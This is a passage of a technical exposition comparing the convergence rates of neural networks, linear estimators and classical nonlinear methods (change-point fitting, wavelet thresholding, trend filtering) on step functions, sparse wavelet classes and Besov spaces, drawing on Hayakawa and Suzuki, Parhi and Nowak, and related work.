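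The network that approximates the jump has one hidden layer, so the widest gap with a matching network guarantee in Hayakawa and Suzuki's paper is not evidence that depth helps. Their abstract blurs this point by presenting linear estimators as representative of shallow methods, although a network with one hidden layer is also shallow. The network's advantage comes from using the observed outputs to choose the points a and b. If an analyst fixed those points in advance and fitted only the output weights by least squares, the network would be a linear estimator, and the n^(−1/2) bound would apply to it.

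### How much the logarithms matter

Taken literally, the network guarantee is worse than the linear rate at most realistic sample sizes. With all other constants set to one, (log n)³/n stays above n^(−1/2) until n reaches about 24 million, where both are close to 0.0002.

| Sample size n | Linear rate, n^(−1/2) | General network bound, (log n)³/n | With a single logarithm, (log n)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
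| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.33 | 0.0069 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.00092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.000014 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00010 | 0.000063 | 0.00000018 |

The three logarithms appear because the theorem covers any piece that a network can approximate to within ε with depth, width and number of nonzero weights all of order log(1/ε). These include polynomial pieces, for which the extra layers are useful. In the entropy bound 2S(L + 1)·log(B(L + 1)(D + 1)/δ), the number of weights S, the depth L and the logarithm itself each grow like log n when ε = 1/n.

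Steps need no such growth. The following derivation is not in Hayakawa and Suzuki's paper, but it uses only their risk inequality and their entropy bound:

- Fix one hidden layer. Each jump takes two units, since a step that stays up until x = 1 needs no descent, and the starting level takes one more. The width is then D = 2k + 1.
- Each of the 2k jump units has an input weight, a threshold and an output weight. The unit for the starting level has a threshold and an output weight. The number of nonzero weights is therefore S = 6k + 2, whatever the sample size.
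- With edges of width 1/n, the squared approximation error is at most C²/(3n), and for large n no weight exceeds B = Cn.
- The entropy at δ = 1/n is then at most 4(6k + 2)·log(4C(k + 1)n²).

For fixed k and C, the last expression grows like log n, so dividing by n gives a risk of order (log n)/n. This rate is below n^(−1/2) at every n because log n is always smaller than √n. The crossing at 24 million therefore comes from the general theorem rather than from the problem.

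The constants are still large. For one jump, with C = 1 and n = 10,000, the entropy bound is about 656. Dividing by n gives 0.066, more than ten times the 0.005 of the best linear estimator at σ = 1. Even the sharper bound therefore does not prove that the network outperforms the best linear estimator at this sample size. A more direct method shows how small the risk can be.

### Fitting the steps directly

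Statisticians were already fitting step functions by least squares long before deep learning, which they call change-point estimation. The method tries every placement of the jumps, averages the outputs on each piece, and keeps the placement with the smallest squared error. It is nonlinear because the outputs determine where the jumps go, but it doesn't use a neural network.

If the function has a single jump of height σ, the standard deviation of the noise, a random-walk calculation puts the fitted jump about three observations away from the true one on average. Each misplaced observation adds about σ²/n to the risk, and estimating the two levels adds about 2σ²/n. The total is roughly 5σ²/n, or 0.0005 for n = 10,000 and σ = 1, which is a tenth of the best linear risk. This calculation assumes one fixed jump and a large sample, and a guarantee for the worst function in the class is slightly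 weaker.

*On Estimation of Isotonic Piecewise Constant Signals* (Gao, Han and Zhang, 2017) gives the exact worst-case rates for fixed inputs and Gaussian noise. The minimax risk is of order σ²·(log log n)/n for one jump and σ²·(log n)/n for any fixed number of jumps that is two or more. Least squares over step functions attains both rates.

The difference comes from how many places noise can look like a feature. With two jumps, a short plateau can sit almost anywhere, so there are nearly n separate candidates. The best of them fits the noise by an amount of order log n. With one jump, a short piece must touch an end of the interval. Pieces of similar length then overlap almost completely, so only about log n of them are distinct, such as the last half, quarter and eighth of the data. The best of these fits the noise by an amount of order log log n, which is about 2.6 at n = 1,000,000, where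 log n is 13.8.

When there are two or more jumps, no method can avoid a single factor of log n, so the one-layer bound of order (log n)/n has the right order. This result depends on the noise. Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case risk for two jumps is at least of order (log n)²/n when the noise has a density proportional to exp(−|x|), which makes large errors more common than under a Gaussian.

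An analyst rarely knows the number of jumps. *Consistencies and rates of convergence of jump-penalized least squares estimators* (Boysen, Kempe and colleagues, 2009) estimates it by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty γ for each jump. If γ shrinks to zero, but more slowly than (log n)/n, the method eventually finds the correct number of jumps and places each to within a distance of order 1/n. For any fixed step function, the method's squared error is of order 1/n in probability. Yao and Au obtained the same rates in 1989, assuming a known upper limit on the number of jumps.

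A program can find the best placement of the jumps without checking every combination. If the last jump comes after observation i, the best fit to the first i observations does not depend on the later ones. The program can therefore work from left to right, storing the best fit to the first i observations for each i and trying every possible position for the last jump. Boysen and colleagues report that this finds the exact minimum in O(n²) steps.

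On step functions, then, a classical method matches the network's rate and has an algorithm that provably finds its minimum. The method is more specialised, though, because step functions approximate smooth curves crudely. Boysen and colleagues note that their estimator cannot compete on functions with more smoothness than one continuous derivative, unless the analyst fits polynomials instead of constants between the jumps.

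## Sparse wavelet expansions: how the gap grows with sparsity

Few real signals consist of a fixed number of flat pieces. A row of pixels in a photograph usually has some strong features and many weaker ones, and more of the weak ones become worth estimating as the amount of data grows. Hayakawa and Suzuki describe such signals with classes of wavelet series whose sorted coefficients shrink at a prescribed speed. As that speed increases, the rate exponent of networks rises from 1/2 towards 1, while the exponent of linear estimators can stay at 1/2.

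### Two conditions on the coefficients

A function in the basic class is a sum of terms aₖ,ₗ·ψₖ,ₗ, where k gives the scale of the wavelet and l its position. Let a(i) be the size of the i-th largest coefficient. The weak ℓp condition requires

a(i) ≤ C₁ · i^(−1/p) for i = 1, 2, 3, …

The sparsity index p lies between 0 and 2, and a smaller p allows fewer large coefficients. With C₁ = 1, for example, the hundredth largest coefficient is at most 0.01 if p = 1 and at most 0.0001 if p = 1/2. The name comes from the slightly stricter ℓp condition, which limits the sum of the p-th powers of the coefficients. For smooth enough wavelets, the ℓp condition describes a Besov class, and Suzuki had already proved network guarantees for classes of this type.

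The weak ℓp condition puts no limit on where the large coefficients lie. A second condition, on the tail, does this:

Σ aₖ,ₗ² over all scales k ≥ m is at most C₂ · 2^(−βm) for m = 0, 1, 2, …

The tail index β is any positive number. A larger β forces the function to keep more of its total size at coarse scales.

The step at x = 1/3 and the line f(x) = x from the introduction to wavelets show the difference. The step has one nonzero Haar coefficient per scale, of size 2^(−k/2)/3 at scale k. These coefficients fall exponentially with rank, so the step satisfies the weak ℓp condition for every p > 0, but its tail sums to (2/9)·2^(−m), which gives only β = 1. The line has 2^k coefficients of size 2^(−3k/2)/4 at scale k. Its i-th largest coefficient is of order i^(−3/2), which gives p = 2/3. Its tail sums to 2^(−2m)/12, which gives β = 2.

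The line is no sparser than its tail index requires. If the squares of all coefficients after the first N sum to at most N^(−β), then the 2N-th largest coefficient can be at most N^(−(1+β)/2). The tail condition alone thus implies a weak ℓp condition with p = 2/(1 + β), which is 2/3 for β = 2. The sparsity index adds information only when it is smaller than this. In terms of

α = 1/p − 1/2,

this means β < 2α. The number α also has a direct meaning: keeping only the N largest coefficients leaves a squared error of order N^(−2α).

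### The network rate

For β ≤ 2α, Hayakawa and Suzuki show that the covering entropy of the class at radius ε is of order ε^(−1/α), up to a logarithm. Setting the squared radius equal to the entropy divided by n, as in Yang and Barron's argument, gives the minimax rate

n^(−2α/(2α+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

The exponent simplifies to 1 − p/2. Hayakawa and Suzuki then prove that, for functions with values between −F and F, the empirical risk minimiser over a suitable network class has risk at most a constant times F²·n^(−2α/(2α+1))·(log n)³.

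Their proof builds a network that approximates the function:

- Drop all scales from m onwards, with m just large enough that 2^(−βm) is at most n^(−(1−p/2)).
- Among the remaining coefficients, keep the N = n^(p/2) largest. The discarded ones have squares that sum to order N^(−2α), which is again n^(−(1−p/2)).
- Build one subnetwork for each kept coefficient. Each is a copy of a small network that approximates the wavelet ψ to within 1/n. Its input weights turn x into 2^k·x − l, which moves the copy to the right place and scale, and its output weight supplies the coefficient.
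- Each copy has order log n weights and order log n layers. The entropy of the whole class is then at most of order N·(log n)³, and dividing by n gives the stated bound.

Finding the right positions adds only a logarithm to the bound. There may be far more than N candidate wavelets, but the network needs units only for the ones it uses, because the weights 2^k and l can scale and shift each copy to match any candidate.

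With a million samples and p = 1/2, the construction keeps about 32 coefficients. The network's width and number of nonzero weights are of order n^(p/2)·log n, and its depth is of order log n. For p = 1/2 and β = 1, the theorem allows the weights to grow like n^(3/2), which is a billion for a million samples.

For the Haar wavelet, depth is again not essential. Six ReLU units in one hidden layer can produce its three jumps, so 6N units can produce the whole approximation. If we count weights as we did for step functions, one factor of log n remains instead of three.

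### The linear rate

A simple linear estimator truncates the series. It estimates each coefficient at scales below m by averaging Yᵢ·ψₖ,ₗ(Xᵢ) over the data, and sets all finer coefficients to zero. With N = 2^m, the tail condition limits the squared error from the omitted coefficients to C₂·N^(−β). For the Haar wavelet, the errors in the estimated coefficients add at most N·(C₂ + σ²)/n. The two terms balance at N = n^(1/(1+β)), where the risk is of order

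n^(−β/(1+β)).

Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that no linear estimator achieves a better rate than truncation. Their argument places a single spike where the estimator gives the observed outputs little weight. To find such a place, they divide the unit interval into m equal parts. If the estimator has worst-case risk R, noise contributes at most R to its total error, and so at most R/m on at least one part. For a linear estimator, the noise can be that low only if predictions on that part give the outputs small weights. They then choose as the true function the largest spike on that part that the tail condition allows, which has squared size of order m^(−β). For m of order n^(1/(1+β)), the small weights cannot reproduce the spike unless R is also of order m^(−β), which gives the bound.

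The sparsity index p, which limits how many coefficients matter, does not appear in this rate. A linear estimator's weights cannot depend on the outputs, so it must allow for a large coefficient at every position permitted by β, the parameter that limits where these coefficients may lie. It can therefore use only the restriction on position, while a network can also use the sparsity.

The two exponents are equal at β = 2α. If β stays fixed and p falls, the network exponent rises and the linear one stays the same. If β is larger than 2α, the tail condition implies a smaller sparsity index, 2/(1 + β), and using this index in the network bound gives the linear exponent, β/(1 + β). In that range, the class has no additional sparsity that networks can exploit and linear estimators cannot.

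The table sets β = 1, the tail index of a single step, so the linear exponent is 1/2. It ignores constants and logarithms.

| Sparsity index p | α | Network exponent | Linear exponent | Coefficients kept at n = 1,000,000 | Samples a network needs for a risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 32 | 460 |
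| 1/4 | 7/2 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 6 | 190 |
| limit 0 | ∞ | 1 | 1/2 | a fixed number | 100 |

A linear estimator needs 10,000 samples in every row. The last row corresponds to functions with a fixed number of pieces, such as step functions.

Hayakawa and Suzuki also define a larger class of functions that are sums of several wavelet series. Each series may use a different wavelet, and may stretch and shift its input. The network bound also holds for this class. If the class includes the Haar wavelet and allows enough stretching, it contains the step functions, because a widely stretched Haar wavelet looks like a single jump on the unit interval. No linear estimator can then have an exponent above 1/2, however large β is, and networks have the better rate whenever p < 1.

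### Where the theorems apply

The results hold under different conditions, which Hayakawa and Suzuki state for 0 < p < 2:

| Result | Tail index | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for all methods, exponent 1 − p/2 | β ≤ 2α | any orthonormal basis |
| Network bound, exponent 1 − p/2 | any β > 0 | function stays between −F and F; small networks can approximate the wavelet |
| Linear lower bound, exponent β/(1 + β) | any β > 0 | one input variable; bounded wavelet on a bounded interval |

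With one input variable and β > 1, the tail condition already bounds every function in the class by the same constant, so the restriction to values between −F and F is unnecessary.

The restriction matters for β < 1. Hayakawa and Suzuki point out that the linear rate can become "arbitrarily slow" while p stays the same, since β/(1 + β) goes to zero with β. They take this to suggest that the gap between networks and linear estimators could be arbitrarily large, but acknowledge that they have no network bound for this case. This is because the linear lower bound uses a spike whose height is of order m^((1−β)/2). For β = 1 the height is constant, so both theorems apply to bounded functions. For β < 1 it grows without limit as n increases, and the network bound does not cover functions with such spikes.

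No better proof can close this gap completely. With probability about 0.37, none of the n random inputs lands on a given spike of width 1/n, and the data then contain no information about it. The tail condition allows the spike a squared size of order n^(−β), so every method has a worst-case risk of at least this order. At β = 0.1, the linear exponent is 0.091, and no method can have an exponent above 0.1. As β goes to zero, every method becomes arbitrarily slow.

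Restricting the class to functions between −F and F excludes the tall spikes, but it also helps linear estimators. A Haar coefficient at scale k can be no larger than F·2^(−k/2). Combined with the weak ℓp condition, this makes the tail index at least 1 − p/2 whatever β is, so a truncated series has an exponent of at least (2 − p)/(4 − p). For p = 1/2 this lower bound is 3/7, compared with an exponent of 3/4 for networks. On bounded functions, sparsity therefore prevents the linear rate from becoming arbitrarily slow. The network exponent exceeds the linear one by less than 1/2, and the difference approaches 1/2 only as p goes to zero.

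### Wavelet thresholding

Wavelet thresholding, a classical method, achieves the same exponents as the network if the analyst knows the right basis. It estimates coefficients in the same way as the truncated series, but covers many more scales and then discards the small estimates. With M coefficients in total, a common threshold is σ·√(2·log M/n), about the size of the largest estimate that noise alone would produce.

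The soft-thresholding inequality from Cai's review bounds the risk, up to a logarithmic factor, by the sum of min(θᵢ², σ²/n). Under the weak ℓp condition, at most about n^(p/2) coefficients exceed the noise level. Each of these contributes σ²/n, and the smaller coefficients together add a term of the same order as the large ones' total, so the sum is of order n^(p/2 − 1), which is the network's rate. The inequality applies when the coefficients are observed with noise. In regression with n samples, soft thresholding can use only wavelets wider than about 1/n, which is enough to reach this rate if β is at least 1 − p/2.

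Suppose the i-th largest coefficient equals 1/i² (so p = 1/2) and lies at an unknown position on scale 3·log₂ i, rounded down. This satisfies the tail condition with β = 1. The second largest coefficient has 8 possible positions, the fourth has 64 and the eighth has 512. The approximate risks below assume σ = 1 and thresholding that leaves the kept coefficients unchanged.

| Sample size | Best truncated series | Thresholding |
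|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 |

With 10,000 samples, the best truncated series estimates 31 coefficients, 28 of which are zero. Thresholding starts from 1,023 coefficients and typically keeps four or five. With a hundred times more data, the risk falls by a factor of about 8 for truncation and about 30 for thresholding, close to the factors of 10 and 32 expected from the exponents 1/2 and 3/4.

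As with step functions, the gap in the exponents therefore comes from nonlinearity and not from the use of a network.

### What a network adds

Thresholding requires a basis in which the function is sparse. A network can learn the shapes, positions and widths of the pieces from the data, so its guarantee extends to the mixed class.

If the wavelets are only shifted and p < 1, thresholding in the ordinary Haar basis keeps its rate. In that basis, a Haar wavelet moved by a third of its width has a few nonzero coefficients at each scale, and their sizes fall by a factor of about √2 for each scale away from the wavelet's own. The sum of many shifted wavelets therefore still satisfies the weak ℓp condition with the same p and a larger constant.

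A change of shape can slow convergence more. Suppose the function is a single wavelet made of a few sloping straight pieces. Its Haar coefficients decay like those of the line x, so p = 2/3 and Haar thresholding has an exponent of 2/3. A ReLU network can produce the sloping pieces with a few units and achieves an exponent of 1, up to logarithmic factors. Other wavelets represent both jumps and slopes with few coefficients, but the analyst must know to choose them. With several input variables, the pieces of functions in the mixed class can also be rotated, which makes a good fixed basis harder to find.

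The network can use fewer parameters because all N subnetworks in the proof approximate the same wavelet. They can share one set of internal weights and differ only in their shift, scaling and output weight. For example, 32 separate subnetworks with 100 weights each need 3,200 weights. If they share one set of 100 weights, the network needs only those and three more parameters for each subnetwork, or about 200 in total.

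Hayakawa and Suzuki show that the entropy bound then grows with the number of copies plus the size of the shared subnetwork, instead of with the product of the two. The shared subnetwork can therefore have about as many weights as there are copies without changing the rate exponent. This allows smooth wavelets that a network of logarithmic size may not approximate well enough. With one input variable, about α + 1 bounded derivatives are enough. Convolutional networks share weights in a similar way, applying the same weights at many positions in an image, but Hayakawa and Suzuki caution that some of their arguments do not apply directly to these networks.

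### When the sparsity is unknown

The threshold σ·√(2·log M/n) contains neither p nor β, so thresholding adapts to the sparsity of the function. But the network theorem requires a class with about n^(p/2)·log n nonzero weights, and an analyst rarely knows p. If the true index is 1/4, a network sized for p = 1 has a guarantee of only about n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−7/8), because its entropy is too large. Making the network too small is worse. If the true index is 1, a network sized for p = 1/4 keeps so few coefficients that its squared error may be of order n^(−1/8).

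One remedy is to fit networks of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to half the data, and choose the one that best predicts the other half. For bounded functions, choosing among so few candidates adds only order (log log n)/n to the risk. But each fit still requires finding the best placement of a given number of nonzero weights, which *Nonconvex Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks and its Optimality* (Ohn and Kim, 2020) describes as computationally intractable.

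They replace the fixed number of weights with a penalty. Their estimator minimises the training error plus

λ · Σⱼ min(|θⱼ|/τ, 1),

where θⱼ runs over all the weights of a large network. A weight larger than τ costs λ whatever its size, and a smaller one costs proportionally less. The penalty is thus a continuous version of counting the nonzero weights. Both λ, which is of order (log n)⁵/n, and τ depend on the sample size but not on the unknown function.

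Ohn and Kim prove that if networks with about ε^(−κ)·(log n)^r nonzero weights can approximate every function in a bounded class to within ε, this estimator has a risk of order n^(−2/(κ+2))·(log n)^(5+r). The estimator does not require κ as an input. They apply the result to several kinds of smooth and piecewise smooth functions, but not to sparse wavelet series. Hayakawa and Suzuki's construction meets the approximation condition for these series with κ = 1/α and r = 1, given a large enough limit on the weights. The resulting exponent is 2α/(2α + 1), the same as when p is known.

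The bound has an extra factor of (log n)⁶, which is about 7 million for a million samples, so it is too loose to be useful at that size. The theory also requires log τ to be below −A·(log n)² for a sufficiently large constant A. Even A = 1 gives a τ of about 2·10^(−21) for n = 1,000. With a threshold this small, the penalty effectively counts nonzero weights, and its slope is zero at nearly every weight value that would arise in computation. Ohn and Kim give a gradient-based algorithm that never increases the penalised error, but it is not guaranteed to find the global minimum, which their theorem assumes.

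Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, can also favour sparse solutions. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) studies networks that sum the outputs of many separate subnetworks, each with L layers. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU subnetwork by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number leaves its output unchanged, provided the thresholds change to match. The penalty is therefore smallest when the subnetwork's scale is spread evenly over its layers. If the subnetwork contributes with overall strength a, this minimum penalty is proportional to |a|^(2/L).

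For L = 2, one subnetwork of strength 1 adds as much to the penalty as four of strength 1/4. For L = 4, the four add twice as much as the one, so the penalty favours a few strong subnetworks over many weak ones. Zhang and Wang use this to prove rates close to the minimax rate for Besov classes. Only the strength of the weight decay needs tuning, and the number of subnetworks has no upper limit. The exponent in their rate approaches the optimal one as L grows. Their bound also contains a term that does not shrink with n but falls exponentially with L, so the depth must grow like log n to make it negligible. Like Ohn and Kim, they assume that training finds the global minimum.

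## Functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others

Statisticians more often describe a function by its smoothness than by its sorted wavelet coefficients, and they usually use Besov spaces when that smoothness varies from place to place. Where the theorem on linear estimators applies, the rate exponents of networks and linear estimators differ by at most 1/6 on these spaces, compared with 1/2 for step functions. This smaller gap appears even on convex classes of continuous functions, so it does not depend on jumps or on a non-convex class.

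### Averaging the roughness

A function on [0, 1] that is zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.01 has a slope of ±200 on the spike and 0 elsewhere. Its largest absolute slope is therefore 200, its root-mean-square slope is 20, and its mean absolute slope is 2. If the spike becomes a hundred times narrower, these become 20,000, 200 and 2. The mean absolute slope stays the same because the narrower spike is steeper over a proportionally shorter stretch.

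All three numbers are calculated by raising the size of the slope to the power p, averaging over the interval, and taking the p-th root. The mean absolute slope has p = 1, the root-mean-square slope has p = 2, and the largest slope is the limit as p → ∞. This averaging index p is different from the sparsity index in the previous section. When p is small, very rough behaviour adds little to the result if it is confined to a small part of the interval.

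A Besov space combines p with a smoothness s, which need not be a whole number. For s below 1, the definition in Suzuki requires the average size of the difference f(x + h) − f(x), computed with index p, to be at most a constant times h^s for every shift h. Larger values of s need higher differences, such as f(x + 2h) − 2f(x + h) + f(x) for s from 1 up to 2. A third index, q, which is ∞ in the version given here, determines how the requirements at different shifts combine but does not affect the rate exponents.

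A jump changes these differences only on a stretch of length about h, so their average is of order h^(1/p). A step function therefore has smoothness 1 if p = 1, smoothness 1/2 if p = 2, and none if p = ∞. A kink, where the slope changes suddenly, has one more degree of smoothness than a jump. For p = 1, the Besov space with s = 1 is close to the class of functions of bounded variation, the space with s = 2 is close to the class of functions whose slope has bounded variation, and so on.

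For smooth enough wavelets, the same condition limits the coefficients at each scale k:

(Σₗ |aₖ,ₗ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ C · 2^(−γk), where γ = s + 1/2 − 1/p.

One large coefficient can use up the whole allowance at its scale, and it may sit at any of the 2^k positions.

### The two rates

In one dimension, the minimax rate over a Besov class is n^(−2s/(2s+1)). The averaging index does not appear in it. If p is below 2, the linear minimax rate is slower:

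n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)).

γ replaces s because of the quadratic hull. Averaging the squares of coefficients turns the limit on their p-th powers at each scale into a limit on their squares with the same bound, 2^(−γk), which is the condition for a Besov class with averaging index 2 and smoothness γ. A linear estimator therefore does no better on the original class than on functions with the lower smoothness γ. For p = 1, the loss in smoothness is half a derivative, which matters less as s grows.

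| Smoothness s, with p = 1 | Sharpest typical feature | Best exponent | Linear exponent | Linear rate divided by best rate at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jump or steep ramp | 2/3 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 2 | kink | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | sudden change of curvature | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1.4 |

Suzuki takes the linear lower bound from Donoho and Johnstone and from Zhang, Wong and Zheng. It holds for one input variable, uniformly distributed inputs, and s > 1/p with p and q at least 1. The first row of the table does not satisfy s > 1/p and relies on the special case s = p = q = 1, which the proposition lists separately.

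When s exceeds 1/p, every function in the class is continuous. Functions in the special case are also continuous, because their slopes are integrable. Arbitrarily steep ramps are therefore enough to produce even the slow rate n^(−1/2), without any jumps.

When p and q are at least 1, the classes are also convex, because they are balls of a norm. Suzuki's remark that non-convexity of the set of target functions is "essentially important" for the gap therefore cannot be right as it stands. The correct reason for the gap is the larger quadratic hull, which he mentions next.

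### Placing the pieces where the function changes

Approximating a function of total variation 1 by a step function with N pieces shows how the choice of pieces produces the two exponents for s = 1. If the pieces have equal width, one may contain a jump of height 1, which gives a squared error of order 1/N. If each piece instead ends as soon as the function has changed by 1/N, about N pieces are still enough, but the error is at most 1/N everywhere, so the squared error is at most 1/N².

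Estimating N levels from noisy data adds an error of order N/n in both cases. Balancing 1/N against N/n gives a rate of n^(−1/2) for equal pieces, and balancing 1/N² against N/n gives n^(−2/3) for adaptive ones. With a million samples, that means about 1,000 equal pieces or 100 adaptive ones. The adaptive pieces are narrow where the function changes quickly and wide where it is nearly flat, so only a method that uses the outputs can place them.

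For other values of s, Suzuki replaces the flat pieces with B-splines. A B-spline is a smooth bump made of polynomial pieces, and its shifted and rescaled copies can approximate any function in a Besov class. His approximation uses copies at every position down to a width of about 1/N. At finer scales, it uses progressively fewer copies, at positions chosen to suit the function. For s = p = 1 and N = 1,024, ignoring constants, it uses all of the roughly 1,000 positions at width 2^-10 but only 32 of the roughly one million positions at width 2^-20.

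The squared error of this approximation is of order N^(−2s). For p between 1 and 2, Suzuki quotes a lower bound for methods that fix N basis functions in advance. On some function in the class, even the best combination of those basis functions has a squared error of order N^(−2γ), because a fixed basis has to cover every position. Balancing each error against N/n again gives the two rates.

A small subnetwork can approximate each B-spline, as in the construction for wavelets. Suzuki concludes that the empirical risk minimiser over networks with about n^(1/(2s+1)) such subnetworks reaches the minimax rate up to logarithms. This holds for bounded functions with s > 1/p − 1/2, a wider range than the linear lower bound covers, and p can be below 1. In d dimensions the exponent becomes 2s/(2s + d), the same as for functions that are equally smooth everywhere.

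### Penalising changes of slope

Classical methods reached the same one-dimensional rates by adding a penalty to the squared error on the data. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a linear estimator, penalises the integral of f″(x)² and attains the linear rate n^(−3/4) for s = 2, up to logarithms. A locally adaptive regression spline, which Mammen and van de Geer studied in 1997, penalises the total variation of the slope instead and attains n^(−4/5).

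The difference comes from squaring. Suppose a fitted curve has to change its slope by 1, either at a single kink or in 100 steps of 0.01. The absolute changes sum to 1 in both cases, but the squared changes sum to 1 for the single kink and to 0.01 for the small steps. A squared penalty therefore favours spreading the kink out, while an absolute penalty is the same either way, so the choice depends on which curve fits the data better.

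Trend filtering is a discrete version that is easier to compute. For evenly spaced inputs, its linear form chooses fitted values u₁, …, uₙ to minimise

Σᵢ (Yᵢ − uᵢ)² + λ · Σᵢ |uᵢ₊₂ − 2uᵢ₊₁ + uᵢ|.

Each term in the second sum is a change of slope, and the absolute value sets many of them exactly to zero, so the fitted function is straight between a few kinks. *Adaptive piecewise polynomial estimation via trend filtering* (Tibshirani, 2013) proved that the method reaches the minimax rate with the right λ. The theorem also covers higher-order versions, which fit quadratic or cubic pieces to functions whose second or third derivative has bounded variation.

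Ordinary weight decay gives a neural network the same penalty. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, consider networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ·ρ(wₖx − bₖ) + c₁x + c₀,

and penalise half the sum of all vₖ² and wₖ². Each unit produces a kink at which the slope changes by |vₖwₖ|. As in Zhang and Wang's subnetworks, the penalty is smallest when the layers share the scale equally. A unit with v = 4 and w = 1, for example, becomes one with v = w = 2, which reduces its penalty from 8.5 to 4, or |vw|. What remains is the sum of the absolute changes of slope.

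In one dimension, a network with at least n − 2 hidden units, trained to a global minimum, is therefore a locally adaptive linear spline and converges at the rate n^(−4/5). Parhi and Nowak say that in this setting such networks perform exactly like the classical methods. Their result does not require a sparse network, and extra units do not worsen the rate because the penalty limits the total change in slope at any width.

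This penalty suits kinks better than jumps. An edge of height 1 and width 0.001 has two slope changes of 1,000 each, so its penalty is 2,000 times that of a kink that changes the slope by 1. A true jump has an infinite penalty, so the guarantee does not cover step functions. For those, the empirical risk minimiser in Hayakawa and Suzuki's theorem uses weights that grow with n.

With several inputs, each hidden unit is a ridge, a function that varies in only one direction, and the penalty becomes Σₖ |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖. With infinitely many units allowed, this sum becomes the function's variation norm, which is the smallest total output weight needed to build the function from ridges of unit slope, up to the treatment of linear parts. For functions of bounded variation norm in d dimensions, Parhi and Nowak prove a minimax exponent of (d + 3)/(2d + 3), which weight-decayed networks attain up to logarithmic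 factors. No linear estimator has an exponent above 3/(d + 3).

At d = 1 the exponents are the familiar 4/5 for the network and 3/4 for a linear estimator, but at d = 10 they are 13/23 and 3/13. With every constant set to one, reaching a risk of 0.01 at d = 10 takes about 3,500 samples for the network and 460 million for a linear estimator. As d grows, the network's exponent approaches 1/2 and the linear estimator's approaches 0. The class is again convex because it is a norm ball.

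Parhi and Nowak assume that training finds a global minimum. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that, for one input, large gradient steps alone impose a similar limit on the variation of the slope, without weight decay. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reaches a much less favourable result for several inputs.

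### Whether depth helps

One hidden layer is enough for the first two rows of the table. A staircase with N adaptively placed steps needs about 2N ReLU units, as in the construction for step functions. Its squared error is of order 1/N², and the entropy bound adds N·(log n)/n. Choosing N of order n^(1/3) therefore gives the exponent 2/3, up to a logarithmic factor. For s = 2, Parhi and Nowak's theorem gives the exponent 4/5.

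The third row is different because a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes a function made of straight pieces. With N pieces, it cannot approximate x² with a squared error below order N^(−4), even though x² is smooth. Balancing this error against N/n gives an exponent of 4/5, which is lower than both the best exponent for s = 3, 6/7, and the linear exponent, 5/6.

Depth removes this limit, since a network with about log n layers can approximate polynomials closely. Changing the activation also removes it. Zhang and Wang point out that one hidden layer with activation ρ(t)^m and a suitable penalty is equivalent to a locally adaptive spline of order m. With m = 2, the pieces are quadratic and the exponent is 6/7. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) shows a similar dependence on m for penalised one-layer networks with this activation. For one input, its bound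 matches the minimax rate over Sobolev classes, up to logarithmic factors, only when the smoothness is below m + 1.

An analyst who uses such an activation has to choose m. The advantage Zhang and Wang see in depth is that a deep subnetwork can learn splines of any order, and different orders in different regions. For functions whose second derivative has bounded variation, the s = 3 row, the exponent in their bound for subnetworks of L layers is

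6(1 − 2/L) / (7 − 2/L).

This exponent approaches 6/7 slowly. It is 0.71 for 10 layers and 0.81 for 30, and exceeds the linear exponent of 5/6 only for more than 62 layers, so the theorem does not prove an advantage over linear estimators at ordinary depths. The theorem also requires s − 1/p > 1, which for p = 1 excludes the first two rows of the table. Tighter proofs may not remove the whole loss. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) report in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* that Jiang and colleagues have since found a lower bound on the risk over a class of deep, norm-bounded networks that grows with the square of the depth.

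If a norm limits the weights, depth adds almost nothing in one dimension. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) extend the variation norm to deep ReLU networks by requiring the absolute weights into each unit after the first hidden layer to sum to at most 1, so the output weights determine the norm. They prove that every function of one variable with norm 1 at any depth has norm at most 2 as a network with one hidden layer. The minimax exponent over these classes is therefore 4/5 at every depth.

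Their proof adds two boundary terms to the total change of slope, one for each end of the interval from −1 to 1. Applying a ReLU never increases this sum. For example, the line f(x) = x has no kink and a boundary term of 1 at each end, so its sum is 2. After a ReLU, the function is flat on the left, so the left boundary term becomes 0, but a kink of size 1 appears at zero and the sum is still 2. Averaging functions does not increase the sum either. The sum is at most 2 for the straight lines that enter the first layer, so it stays at most 2 in every later layer.

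The theorem is consistent with the benefit of depth for s = 3, because Suzuki's networks limit the number of nonzero weights but let the size of those weights, and so the norm, grow with n. With more than one input, depth also lets networks represent new functions under the norm constraint. Nakhleh and Nowak give the example of a pyramid, max(a − ‖x − c‖₁, 0), which has a finite norm with two hidden layers but an infinite norm with one.

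### Simulated functions with uneven smoothness

Zhang and Wang tested their parallel network on a Doppler function, whose oscillations slow from left to right, and on a function that is piecewise linear in one part and piecewise cubic in another. Over ten repetitions, its error closely followed that of trend filtering and wavelet denoising, although its best error was slightly higher. Smoothing splines blurred the rougher side. After training, most subnetworks had shrunk to constants, as expected from the sparsity argument. An ordinary fully connected network, the architecture practitioners use most, behaved more like a smoothing spline and did not appear to be locally adaptive.

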